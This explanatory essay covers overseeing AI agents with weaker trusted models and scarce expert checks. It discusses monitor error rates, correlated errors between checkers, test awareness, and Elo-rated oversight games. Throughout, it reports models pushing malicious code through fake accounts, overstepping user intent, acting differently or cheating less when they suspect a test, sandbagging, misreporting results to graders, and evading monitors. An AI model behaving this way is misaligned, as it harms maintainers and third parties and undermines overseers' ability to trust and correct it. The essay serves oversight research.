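# Overseeing advanced AI with weaker trusted models and a small budget of expensive checks

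## Why combine a weaker trusted model with scarce expensive checks

Scalable oversight is a branch of AI safety research that looks for ways to judge the work of AI systems when good judgments are expensive or people find the work hard to follow. The need has grown with AI agents, which are models that carry out long tasks by themselves using tools such as a command line or a web browser. An agent can write and run code all night. Someone still has to judge whether the code is good and whether it does harm, but few people can do that, and they take a long time.

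One option is to have a second AI system do the judging. Developers now typically use one frontier agent to monitor another, according to *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the AI Security Institute (AISI), the UK government body that tests models before release. But people can often vouch least for the behaviour of the most capable systems, and a check by a system nobody can vouch for settles little. An older or smaller model may deserve more trust but understand less of what it reads. Careful expert review is better than either, but there is never enough of it. This is why there is interest in using all three together.

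### The three resources

An *untrusted model* is a capable AI system whose good behaviour nobody has established well enough to rely on. Such a model may still behave well nearly all the time. AISI notes that developers cannot yet guarantee that their agents will always act as intended. In July 2026, for example, models being tested for their hacking skills took unsanctioned actions against real people uninvolved in the test. In the worst case, which AISI (2026) later investigated, Anthropic's Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a software project and created fake accounts to press the project's maintainer into accepting it. No real-world harm followed, but the model was able to attempt this without being asked.

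A *trusted model* is a model we have good reason to think will not deliberately mislead its overseers, though what counts as good reason is a hard question. It is usually weaker than the AI it oversees, but it is cheap and fast enough to read everything that AI produces. We trust only its honesty, so it can still miss a security hole in a page of code and sincerely report that the code is safe.

An *expensive check* is a reliable but scarce judgment, such as an expert's review or a long investigation by an advanced system. The *oversight budget* is the number of these checks, or hours of checking, available to a developer. The checks are only relatively reliable, because even the best available reviewers sometimes disagree. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) found only moderate agreement among several reviewers who labelled the same 125 agent actions as risky or not, with a Fleiss' kappa of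 0.52 (1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than chance).

### Three simple policies

Any combination has to beat what a developer could do with less trouble, and there are three obvious candidates.

A developer who used only the trusted model would give up a lot of ability. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measures ability by "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that a model completes half the time. *METR Time Horizons*, an analysis from early 2026, estimated that time horizons were growing about tenfold a year. At that pace, a trusted model one year behind the frontier can handle tasks only about a tenth as long as the best model can.

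The developer could also use the untrusted model unchecked. A quarter of interactive sessions with Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, start with all permission requests turned off, according to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). The user keeps the model's full speed and ability but gives up the chance to stop a bad action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* lists cases in which agents deleted branches of a remote code repository after misreading an instruction, uploaded an engineer's access token to an internal computing cluster, and tried to alter a production database. In each case the agent was trying to help but went further than the user intended.

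Running expensive checks on everything costs money and causes delays. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) observes that effective oversight can undermine the main selling point of agents, which is that they work without supervision. A worse problem is that people who have to check everything stop checking well.

Claude Code's older default asked users to approve commands one by one, and they approved 97% of the requests. To find out how closely people read such requests, Anthropic hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study and, partway through each session, swapped one request for a plainly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while an automated check blocked 89% of the same commands. Engineers guarding their own systems may well do better, since the testers worked in a mock environment with nothing of their own at stake and Anthropic had a product to recommend.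 It is harder for these caveats to explain why testers blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more requests.

Those testers were only glancing, which hardly counts as an expensive check. *Oversight Has a Capacity* compares two imaginary guards, one that sends a human reviewer five actions a day and one that sends five hundred. By the three-hundredth routine request, the second guard's reviewer is tired and clicking "approve", so a dangerous action late in the pile gets approved with the rest, even though most people think this guard is safer. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) uses the term "oversight saturation" for when agents act faster than people can review them, and warns that it can begin long before any visible failure. A developer who tries to check everything may therefore pay for reviewers and get almost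 no real checking.

### How much judgment a budget buys

In *Scalable oversight as a quantitative rather than qualitative problem* (July 2024), AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris argued that the typical difficulty in overseeing AI systems is the number of actions they take. People could judge nearly any one action if they spent long enough on it, but they can't spend that long on each. Shlegeris considers this case more central than the one people often use to explain scalable oversight, in which an AI system is so advanced that no human could understand what it does. On his account, a developer has some budget per action, and a good oversight technique produces better judgments for the same money.

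Suppose a team has 100 hours of expert time a week to check the 10,000 actions its agents take in that week. If the experts divide their time evenly, each action gets 36 seconds, which is enough to catch blatant problems and not much else. If a trusted model could safely clear 9,900 of the actions, the experts could spend an hour on each of the other 100. The benefit depends almost entirely on whether the model can clear that many actions without letting harmful ones through.

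The discussion under the essay gives an example of how a reviewer would spend the hour. An AI system has fixed a bug and submitted its changes to a code base. The reviewer has to rate the work and decide whether it is actively harmful, for instance because it opens a security hole. To do this, the reviewer has to understand the relevant parts of the code, the tests that the AI added and the purpose of the change, and might also read the full record of what the agent did. The reviewer only has to judge how good this fix is, not work out the best possible one.

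Shlegeris gives two reasons for thinking that the budget is usually the main constraint on oversight. First, developers have to oversee many actions, so nobody will give each one a budget anywhere near that of the whole project. Second, much of the risk, on this view, comes from early transformative models that are not far beyond human ability. A harmful action by such a model could plausibly escape 36 seconds of scrutiny, but probably not if the whole project's budget were spent on examining it. Readers who expect the danger to come mainly from systems far beyond human ability have less reason to accept this argument, and should expect less from careful budgeting.

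*Balancing Label Quantity and Quality for Scalable Elicitation* (Mallen and Belrose, 2024) traces this idea to the 2016 paper by Amodei and colleagues that introduced scalable oversight, which treated the problem as one of making high-quality supervision cheaper. *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science* (2026) presents a similar view from an engineering perspective, describing the supervision of a fleet of agents as a problem of deciding which agents deserve a person's limited attention.

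A budget for checks can fall short on what Shlegeris calls throughput and latency. Throughput is too low when the money runs out before enough outputs have had a good enough check, and latency is too high when the checks come too late. The two problems need different remedies. Hiring ten more reviewers raises throughput, but it doesn't reduce latency if each review still takes three days. Delays leave an agent idle while it waits for approval, and training that updates a model as it goes works less well on outdated judgments.

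When OpenAI monitors its own training and test runs, automated detectors pass suspicious activity to stronger investigating systems. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) sets a target of 30 minutes for an alert once the monitoring has surfaced a concern. For the most serious alerts, staff then have 30 minutes to establish that it was a false alarm; otherwise they are expected to pause the run. These delays are short for an organisation but far too long to stop a command that wipes a disk in a second, so irreversible actions have to be checked before they are carried out.

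The budget per action has to be adjusted for agents that run for days. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that monitoring single actions is no longer enough to track the intent of such an agent's whole course of work. Each step may look harmless even when the sequence is harmful. Checks must then cover a long record, so each expensive check uses more of the budget.

Some actions are also too subtle to check on any budget. Shlegeris concedes that when a proper check would cost more than the entire project, being unable to afford it is effectively the same as being unable to check at all. A comment under the essay points to obfuscated arguments as one source of such cases. These arguments reach a wrong conclusion through so many steps that nobody can find the faulty one. Using reviewers' time better does little against them.

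### Where the resources can be combined

A developer can apply the trusted model and the expensive checks before anyone uses an output, in later audits, and during training.

Before an output is used, a quick check either lets it through or escalates it to a more expensive check. Claude Code's newer "auto mode" works roughly this way. Fixed rules let harmless actions through, such as reading a file. A model then gives a fast yes-or-no verdict on each remaining action, with instructions to block when in doubt, and reasons at length only about the actions it flags. After three refusals in a row or twenty in a session, a person steps in. Of the three arrangements, only this one can prevent an irreversible mistake, but it is also where delay matters most, because the agent is waiting.

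In an audit, somebody examines a selection of the work after it has gone ahead. The examination can take days because nobody is waiting for it, but any bad action it finds has already happened. That is tolerable for a flawed draft and much less so for leaked data. Audits also help a developer judge the cheap check, since a careful look at outputs that it passed will show some of what it misses. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists audits of current internal traffic among the ways the company evaluates its monitoring, alongside tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

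In training, judgments become labels that the model learns from. Some are *weak labels*, which are cheap but often wrong, and others are *reliable labels*, which cost more but are mostly right. Mallen and Belrose found that with a middling budget, buying a mixture of the two produced a more accurate model than spending the same amount on either kind alone. Their tasks were simple classification problems, which are very different from judging an agent's conduct. The stakes are also different in training, because an error in the labels can affect everything the model does afterwards.

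### Base rates, false alarms and misses

Whether a cheap check helps depends on three numbers. The *base rate* is the share of outputs that are bad. The *false alarm rate* is the share of good outputs the check flags. The *miss rate* is the share of bad outputs it lets through.

Anthropic has published false alarm and miss rates for auto mode. The fast filter alone had a false alarm rate of 8.5% and a miss rate of 6.6%. Adding the slower second look cut the false alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. Suppose the team from before, with its 10,000 actions and 100 hours of expert time, faces 100 bad actions, a base rate of 1%, and an expert reviews every action the check flags.

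| | Fast filter alone | Filter, then second look |
|---|---|---|
| Bad actions flagged | 93 | 83 |
| Bad actions missed | 7 | 17 |
| Good actions flagged | 842 | 40 |
| Share of flags that are real | 10% | 67% |
| Expert time per flag | 6 minutes | 49 minutes |

The fast filter catches ten more bad actions than the two-step check, but it raises so many false alarms that the expert has only six minutes for each flagged action. The two-step check gives the expert time to examine each one properly. Which is better depends on how much an expert can tell in six minutes. The 17% figure is also uncertain, since Anthropic measured it on only 52 real cases.

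The base rate matters as much as the quality of the check. If only 10 of the 10,000 actions are bad, the same two-step check raises about 48 flags, of which 8 are real. With the fast filter alone, roughly one flag in ninety is real, and a reviewer who sees that many false alarms will soon expect every flag to be false.

Early research found that well-designed combinations of trusted weak models, untrusted strong models and scarce human review can do much better than any single source of oversight, according to the survey of related work in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The paper's own experiment, at Google DeepMind, concerned user requests for help with cyberattacks. An activation probe (a small classifier that reads a model's internal numerical states) judged every request, and a language model judged only those on which the probe was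 unsure. The pair made slightly fewer errors than the language model alone, at about one-fiftieth of the cost. The margins of error overlap, so the gain in accuracy may not be real, but the saving is far too large to be measurement error and could pay for more expensive checks elsewhere.

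## When a weaker model can be trusted as a checker

A checker has to meet two requirements. It must not try to mislead the people who rely on it, and it must not fail in the same places as the model it checks. Even an honest checker is of little use if it shares that model's blind spots. In *Towards embedded evaluations for AI monitoring*, monika_j and Hobbhahn (2026) propose that independent evaluators work inside AI companies and test separately whether a company's monitors can detect a misbehaving agent and whether the monitors deserve trust. They also note that companies often build monitors from their own internal models. Such a monitor may be nearly as capable as the agent it watches and have had similar training, so neither requirement is easy to establish.

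### Too little ability to deceive

The simplest reason to trust a weak model is that it couldn't deceive anyone for long if it tried. To cover up security holes in another model's code, a checker would have to spot them, have some reason to hide them, and write reports that a careful reader would believe. It would have to do this over thousands of outputs without revealing the deception in its *chain of thought*, the reasoning text that a model writes before it answers or acts. This argument is attractive because it assumes nothing about the model's goals, which are much harder to measure than its abilities, though those are hard to measure too.

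A model's weakness is less reason to trust it as a checker than to trust it with complicated work. Sabotaging a research project requires doing something clever, whereas a dishonest checker only has to report that a bad output looks fine. The difficulty is mostly in knowing when to lie and never writing down the reason.

Newer models are also getting better at solving problems without writing out their steps. In tests by AISI, earlier models working this way could only solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student up to about 6 minutes. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take about 40 minutes, according to a Chinese news report on the tests, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). This makes the argument from inability hard to make for a current model, though a developer can still make it for an old one.

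Also, a low score proves that a model lacks an ability only if the model was trying. A model that is good at deception could use that skill to fail a deception test deliberately and look safe. Developers do examine this possibility. For example, the weapons-risk assessment in Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has a section on test awareness and deliberate underperformance. The worry is far-fetched for models from a few years ago, but it becomes less so with each generation.

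### Good behaviour in tests

A developer can also put a model in situations where it could do harm and count how often it does. For example, UK AISI simulated the work of models inside an AI company to see whether versions of Claude Mythos Preview and Opus 4.7 would sabotage the safety research they were helping with. To test a checker, the developer can plant flaws in a set of outputs and compare its verdicts. If the checker catches a flaw in code it believes a person wrote but passes the same flaw in code by another AI, its misses look less like honest mistakes.

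Results from such tests apply to ordinary use only if the model would act the same way there. In December 2026, AISI reported that in 96% of cases a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation. Other developers' models show similar signs. 凤凰网科技 reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that evaluators were reading its chain of thought, and that OpenAI's agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they were told about a monitor.

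Suppose a model behaves well in all 1,000 runs of a test. If those runs are a fair sample of how it acts in use, a developer can be 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 0.3% of the time. If the developer discards the 96% of runs in which the model considered that it might be in a test, only 40 remain, and the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 7%.

Discarding every run in which the model wrote that it might be in a test is the strictest way to count. Some of the discarded runs may be good evidence, because a model can raise that possibility and then behave exactly as it would have anyway. But the 40 remaining runs may include some in which the model recognised the test without writing that it had.

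A developer needs to know how much a model's suspicion that it is being tested changes its behaviour. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, complains that Anthropic's published assessment of Mythos 5.2 gives almost no estimate of the effect's size or direction. Anthropic did look at how often test awareness seemed to matter. An investigator with tools for reading the model's internal states went through each audit transcript, and a judge scored the evidence from 1 to 10. In 43% of the transcripts the score was 6 or higher, meaning that the internal signs of awareness connected to a concrete choice the model made. The figures for three earlier Claude models were between 32% and 36%. These figures don't show whether the choices would have been worse without the awareness.

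One small experiment suggests that a model may cheat less when it is told it is being tested. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave models a task with a tempting shortcut, with and without a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and 7% with it. Its predecessor, Fable 5.1, hardly changed, going from 57% to 53%. The work took a couple of days and used one artificial task, and peralice calls the results very tentative. If they hold up, a test that Fable 5.2 recognised would understate its cheating about fivefold.

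The same investigation shows how people who review such tests can be misled. Fable 5.2 had cheated on almost none of the tasks in a larger set. When an automated grader flagged some runs, peralice skimmed them and dismissed the flags as false alarms because the model's account of its work was so plausible. A closer inspection showed that the model had misreported the numbers its code used.

Bad behaviour in a test is informative even when the model suspects it is being tested. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in 9 of 43 runs in the July 2026 hacking tests. Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) reran the situation in simulation in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour in UK AISI's July 2026 Security Incident*. They found that the model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that its targets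 were simulated. It also often attacked in situations where it said, when asked directly, that an attack would harm real people. They recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence of misalignment whether or not the model thought the situation was real. Developers can therefore use tests to rule out a checker much more easily than to show that it can be trusted.

Even a clear improvement in behavior can be interpreted in two ways. Newer models behaved better than Mythos 5 in this investigation, but Anthropic and AISI disagree on whether this is due to better training or greater awareness of being tested, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

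A developer would want to check all of these models rather than use them as the trusted checker. Good test results are stronger evidence when they come from an older model that is less able to recognise a test. A developer can also watch what the checker does in real use. Institute for Security and Technology's *What Anthropic’s Mythos Preview Tells Us About AI Loss of Control Risk* argues for relying less on tests before release and more on staged deployment and live monitoring. For a checker, this could mean that experts re-examine some of its everyday verdicts. A model has less reason to treat its ten-thousandth routine verdict as a test, but this evidence comes only after people have begun to depend on the checker, and gathering it uses some of the oversight budget.

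### What inspection of internals adds

Researchers often can't tell from behaviour alone whether a checker lied or made a mistake. If it passes a security hole, the verdict is the same whether or not it noticed the hole. Researchers can sometimes separate these cases by examining the model's internal states. Anthropic reported that Mythos 5 still sometimes took reckless or destructive actions in service of a user's goals, and that its internal states indicated it was aware of transgressing at the time. Similar internal states in a checker that had just called a bad output safe would be strong evidence against trusting it.

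Inspection can also help with test awareness. Yalvaçer's *An In-Depth Analysis of the Claude Mythos System Card* reports that Anthropic looks for signs that a model has recognised a test without saying so, and studies what happens when researchers suppress those signs. If the model behaves just as well with its suspicion suppressed, its good behaviour in tests regains much of its value as evidence.

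These readings need checking too. To build a lie detector, researchers need examples of the model lying, and lies produced on request may not resemble those the model tells for its own purposes. The detector may be picking up something other than lying. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) cites earlier findings that probes can pick up prominent features unrelated to truth, and that a probe trained on one kind of task may not work on another. If an inspection finds no sign of lying, the model may be honest, or the researchers may have measured the wrong thing.

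The case for a checker's honesty therefore has to rest on several pieces of weak evidence. It is strongest when the model is too limited to plan a lasting deception, has a clean record in tests it probably didn't recognise as tests, and shows nothing suspicious in its internals. Old models fit this description much better than new ones.

### How a trusted model falls behind

An older model used as a checker quickly falls behind the models it checks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's November 2026 update, reports that time horizons double about every 3.6 months, which fits the tenfold yearly growth mentioned earlier. If that holds, a checker *m* months older than the model it checks has a time horizon shorter by a factor of 2^(m/3.6), which is about 3 at six months and 32 at eighteen. The best public models now have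 time horizons of about 27 hours, so a checker a year older would manage tasks of two or three hours.

A developer can respond by regularly promoting newer models to the role of trusted checker. To keep the checker's time horizon within a factor of four of the frontier, the developer must replace it before it falls more than 7.2 months behind. If gathering evidence that a candidate is honest takes three months, over 40% of those 7.2 months will pass before the candidate starts work. Each new candidate is also likely to be better at recognising tests and reasoning silently, so the evidence gets weaker while the developer needs it sooner.

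Checkers may become outdated more slowly than this. METR's trend comes largely from software tasks whose answers a computer can check. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that models did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations models designed for them useful. Reviewing another model's work often requires this kind of judgment. If models are improving at it more slowly, a year-old checker is less outdated, but replacing it with a new one would also help less.

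The measurements are also rough. For the January version of its time horizons, METR (2026) had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and had estimated the rest. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares benchmark-based estimates with what OpenAI and Google have published about real work inside their companies. At an 80% success rate, the benchmark-based task lengths were 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and OpenAI's figure was growing far more slowly than the benchmark-based one. These are reasons to doubt the exact factor of ten, but they don't remove the gap. How much the gap hurts is a separate question, because a checker doesn't need to be able to do a task to judge it.

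### How often two checkers miss the same thing

Even when a checker is honest, a second opinion helps only if the second checker tends to make different mistakes. This applies both when two models review the same output and when one model reviews another's work for errors the other missed. A *shared error* is one that both models make, so neither exposes it. Because the models agree, nothing gets escalated.

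The rate of shared errors follows from three numbers. Take only the claims that are in fact false. Let E₁ equal 1 when the first checker wrongly accepts a claim and 0 when it rejects it, and define E₂ likewise for the second checker. The averages of E₁ and E₂ are the checkers' error rates, p₁ and p₂. The product E₁E₂ equals 1 only when both checkers accept the claim, so its average is the rate of shared errors. Covariance is the average of a product minus the product of the averages:

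Cov(E₁, E₂) = P(both accept) − p₁p₂

The correlation ρ is this covariance divided by the two standard deviations. A quantity that is 1 with probability p and otherwise 0 has a standard deviation of √(p(1−p)). Substituting and rearranging gives:

P(both accept) = p₁p₂ + ρ·√(p₁(1−p₁)·p₂(1−p₂))

The first term is the overlap that would occur if the errors were independent. The second is the extra overlap from the checkers finding the same claims hard.

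If two checkers have error rates of 10% and 5% and their errors are independent, both will be wrong on 0.10 × 0.05, or 0.5%, of cases. Correlated errors raise that rate by the correlation times √(0.10 × 0.90 × 0.05 × 0.95), which is about 0.065. A correlation of 0.3 therefore adds roughly 2 percentage points, for a total of about 2.5%. The total can't exceed 5%, because both checkers can't be wrong more often than the better one is, so the correlation at these error rates can be at most about 0.69.

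| Correlation of errors | False claims that both accept | Better checker's errors that the other exposes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5% | 90% |
| 0.3 | 2.5% | 51% |
| 0.69 (maximum) | 5% | None |

For the team with 10,000 actions a week, of which 100 are bad, two independent checkers would together miss one bad action every two weeks. With a correlation of 0.3, they would miss two or three a week. At the maximum correlation, they would miss five a week, the same number the better checker would miss alone, so adding the second checker would have no benefit.

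This all applies to honest mistakes on a given set of claims. If a capable model deliberately produced the kind of bad output that its checkers overlook, the checkers' average error rates would no longer be very informative.

### Errors converge as models improve

Two large studies from 2025 found that different models make the same mistakes far more often than chance would predict. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on one public leaderboard and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on another. They measured how often two models picked the same wrong answer when both were wrong. On the 71-model leaderboard, each question had three wrong answers, so random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. On the 349-model leaderboard, they matched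 42% of the time, compared with 13% for random errors.

Models from the same company, or with the same underlying architecture, agreed more on their errors. More accurate models also had more similar errors, even after Kim and colleagues allowed for these factors. One model from Google and another from the company Writer gave the same answer on 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between them. A developer who buys a second checker from another company therefore can't be sure that it will catch the errors the first one misses.

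*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) reached the same conclusion with a different measure. Raw agreement is misleading because accurate models often agree simply by both being right. Two independent models that are each right 90% of the time will both be right on 81% of questions. The paper's measure, CAPA, subtracts the agreement expected by chance given the two models' accuracy, then divides by the largest possible excess over chance. It also uses the probability each model gives to every answer, and counts two different wrong answers as a disagreement. A score of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would. Models' scores with one another rose as they became more capable.

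Goel and colleagues then tested how a judge's similarity to a model affects the marks it gives. Nine models marked free-text answers by 39 models as right or wrong, without an answer key. Every judge gave higher marks to models more similar to itself, and the effect remained after the researchers controlled for those models' actual accuracy. For example, a large Qwen model marked 71% of a small Qwen model's answers as right, but only 67% of a large Llama model's. On multiple-choice versions of the questions, where the researchers had the correct answers, the Llama model scored 51% and the small Qwen model 41%.

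The models in both studies are old, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from reviewing an agent's work. Mistakes in the answer keys may also account for part of the trend. If a key is wrong, two good models that both give the right answer will appear to share an error, and such questions make up a larger fraction of the apparent errors as models improve. These mistakes probably don't explain the whole trend, though, since companies train their models on similar text with similar methods.

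Convergence makes it harder to choose a checker. Suppose the model under review errs on 10% of false claims. An old checker errs on 20%, and its errors have a correlation of 0.2 with the model's. A newer checker errs on only 5%, but with a correlation of 0.5. By the formula, the old checker would leave 4.4% of the false claims undetected and the newer one 3.8%. The newer checker does slightly better here, but it would do worse if its correlation were somewhat higher, so a developer needs to know both the error rate and the correlation.

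### Why a different model family helps so little

A common precaution is to choose a checker from another developer's model family. Gorbett and colleagues tested this in November 2026 with 15 open-weight models, which anyone can download, from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Qwen and GPT-J families. The largest, with 405 billion parameters, was over 200 times the size of the smallest. The models judged claims from five datasets, which covered plain facts, common misconceptions, questions about a passage, whether one sentence follows from another, and whether a film review is favourable. They counted how often both models in a pair accepted a false claim, across 498 combinations of a model pair and a dataset.

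The researchers took two verdicts from each model, one from its text answer, based on the probability it gave to "yes", and one from an activation probe on its internal states. For a fair comparison, they matched how often the two methods called a claim true. Pairs of text answers then jointly accepted 13.3% of the false claims, and pairs of probes jointly accepted 9.1%.

The probes did better because they were more accurate, not because models differ more internally than in what they write. The chance term in the formula fell from 9.3% to 5.4%, while the correlation term fell only from 4.0% to 3.7%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those of the text answers, and a second probe exposed only about 40% of the better probe's errors.

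Pairs of models from different families made less similar errors than pairs from the same family. With the main type of probe, the average correlation fell from 0.36 within families to 0.26 across them. But shared errors fell only from 9.8% to 8.9% of false claims, and with another type of probe they rose from 8.4% to 8.9%.

Most of this follows from the formula. Correlation accounts for only about half of the shared errors, and the rest would occur even if the errors were independent, so cutting the correlation by about a quarter reduces shared errors by only about one percentage point. Less accurate models can cancel that gain, and two of the five families each consisted of a single, rather weak model that could appear only in cross-family pairs. When the researchers left out those two families, the correlation still fell, but shared errors again fell by about one point with the main probe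 and did not fall with the other.

Individual pairs differed far more, with both models making the same error on anywhere from 0.5% to 29% of false claims. A developer would learn much more by measuring how often two candidate models share errors than by looking at who made them. These percentages are unlikely to apply to current monitors, because the models tested gave one-word verdicts on short claims with no chance to reason first. Gorbett and colleagues suspect that errors may overlap more when one model judges text that another has written.

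### Finding shared errors without knowing the answers

Measuring shared errors this way requires knowing which claims are false, which in real use is what the checkers are supposed to find out. Gorbett and colleagues offer a partial way around this. They give both checkers two statements of which exactly one must be true, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both checkers contradict themselves by accepting both statements, they must have accepted the same false claim, and nobody has to know which one it was to detect the error. The share of pairs on which this happens is the *consistency floor*, the lowest the shared error rate can be.

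Suppose two checkers judge 100 such pairs and both accept the false statement in 10 of them. In 6 of the 10, they also both accept the true statement, so the test reveals 6 shared errors. In the other 4, at least one checker rejects the true statement, and the test can't distinguish that from a sound verdict. The test therefore gives a floor of 6% for the shared error rate, which is actually 10%.

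The researchers ran the test on four of their five datasets, leaving out the claims about misconceptions because they don't come in suitable pairs. After they corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, the floor accounted for 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text answers. On the three harder datasets, 8% to 37% of what two models both accepted was false, and the test could prove without any labels that at least 2% to 11% was false.

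A high floor is a clear reason to distrust a pair of checkers, but they may be untrustworthy even when the floor is low, because a checker that has learned to be consistent will seldom contradict itself, however often it is wrong. The researchers had trained the probes on both statements of each pair, and the floor accounted for only 5% to 39% of the probes' shared errors on the harder datasets. In practice, someone also has to write the statement pairs, and if both statements in a pair are true, accepting both doesn't show that a checker is wrong.

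The floor shows that shared errors exist but doesn't identify most of them, so Gorbett and colleagues also trained a detector to find them by ranking the claims that two probes had accepted. On familiar kinds of claim, shared errors made up 31% to 48% of the tenth it ranked highest, compared with 5% to 18% of a random selection. It did much worse on datasets it hadn't seen. Comparing the two models' internal states added nothing, since a detector that used only the better model's states worked just as well. Probes trained simply to tell true claims from false ones worked even better.

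A developer can also measure shared errors directly by giving both checkers outputs that experts already know to be bad. If the checkers miss 10% and 5% of bad outputs, about 5 in every 1,000 would get past both if their errors were independent, and about 25 if the errors had a correlation of 0.3. With a set of 1,000 bad outputs, a difference that large is unlikely to be due to chance, but a set of 100 is too small to show it reliably. Confirming 1,000 bad outputs would use up many expensive checks, but the developer could reuse the set on each new candidate, as long as none of them had trained on it.

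## How well a weaker model can judge a stronger one

A checker far behind the frontier can still be useful if judging work takes less ability than producing it. How much less depends on the task and on the *capability gap*, or how much stronger the overseen model is than its checker.

### When checking is easier than producing

A model usually has to search through many possibilities to produce a good answer, but a checker can reject a bad one by finding a single flaw. Few people could find the prime factors of 8,051 in their heads, but anyone with a pencil can confirm that 83 × 97 equals 8,051.

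Formal proofs have the same property. A proof assistant is a program that checks every step of a proof against fixed rules of logic. It can confirm a proof it could never have found, no matter how capable or dishonest the proof's author was. Someone still has to make sure the formal statement matches the claim they care about. Tests check code in a similar way but cover less, because a program can pass every test and still fail on an input nobody tried.

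Open-ended research advice has no such shortcut. In *The Ideation–Execution Gap*, Si, Hashimoto and Yang (2025) recruited 43 researchers to carry out one research idea each. An AI system had written 24 of the ideas and human experts had written 19. Before the work began, expert reviewers rated the AI's ideas 6.0 out of 10 for expected effectiveness and the human ideas 4.8. Each researcher then spent about 100 hours on the project. When reviewers scored the finished projects, the AI's ideas had dropped to 4.1 and the human ideas were still at 4.8. The scores before and after were mostly weakly correlated, so experts could tell little from a proposal about how it would turn out. The team from earlier, with 100 hours of expert time a week, could check about one idea a week by trying it.

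The AI system in that study is old, but newer agents also seem to be poor judges of research plans. *rTaste* (2026) had agents propose five experiments based on a new paper, predict the results and rank the proposals. It found no evidence that an agent's top-ranked proposal was better than the first one it wrote.

### Stronger models make errors that are harder to catch

Even where checking is easier, it gets harder as the overseen model improves. In *Variation in Verification* (Zhou, Xu et al., 2025), 15 models checked one another's answers to questions in maths, general knowledge and reasoning. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong maths solutions by a small Llama model but only 17% of those by the stronger Qwen3-32B. The weaker models tended to contradict themselves or make visible slips, while the stronger ones tended to make a mistake early on and reason consistently from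 it, so the solution looked sound.

A stronger model also makes fewer errors, but the number that go undetected may not fall much if the checker catches a smaller share of them. Suppose a weak model is wrong 40% of the time and its checker catches 68% of the errors. About 13% of all its answers are then wrong and undetected. If a stronger model is wrong only 15% of the time but the checker catches 17% of the errors, about 12% of its answers are still wrong and undetected.

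Zhou and colleagues also found that checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, instead of taking full advantage of checking being easier than solving. A checker could therefore reject a correct solution because its own was wrong. On hard problems, 39% of the wrongful rejections involved such a mistake. Using a better checker didn't reliably help either. When the model under review was strong, GPT-4o improved the results little more than a model with 7 billion parameters did. All these models are now old, and the questions had short, definite answers, so the percentages themselves won't carry over to agents' work.

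### Measuring oversight with Elo ratings

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to predict how oversight would fare at different capability gaps. They treated it as a game between a "Guard", usually the weaker model, and a "Houdini", which tries to defeat the Guard's oversight. After many games between different pairs of models, they gave each model one rating for its skill as a Guard and another for its skill as a Houdini. They used the Elo system from chess, in which the difference between two ratings predicts who will win:

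P(Guard wins) = 1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

Here E_G is the Guard's rating and E_H is Houdini's. Each side wins half the time when their ratings are equal. A Guard rated 400 points lower wins about 9% of games.

These ratings measure skill at one game, which isn't the same as general ability. For general ability, the researchers used ratings from Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer. They then proposed a curve linking a model's general ability g to its skill E at a particular game:

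- E = E₁ when g is below a threshold g₁
- E = E₁ + α(g − g₁) when g is between g₁ and g₂
- E = E₂ when g is above g₂

The curve is flat at first because a player needs some minimum ability to play at all. A slightly cleverer toddler still loses every game of chess. Skill then rises in a straight line, and the slope α is the skill gained per point of general ability. Finally the curve levels off, since two perfect players of noughts and crosses always draw, however intelligent they are. Models playing a simple counting game roughly followed this pattern.

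The researchers then ran four games that resemble oversight more closely. For each, they estimated how often oversight would succeed against a Houdini 400 points above the Guard in general ability.

| Game | What the Guard has to do | Who gains more from general ability | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | Pick the right answer after two models argue for opposite ones | Guard | 51.7% |
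| Mafia | Find the one secret opponent in a group of players | Guard | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Notice a hidden flaw in a program | Houdini | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Keep a fictional company's AI from escaping in a simulated story | Guard | 9.4% |

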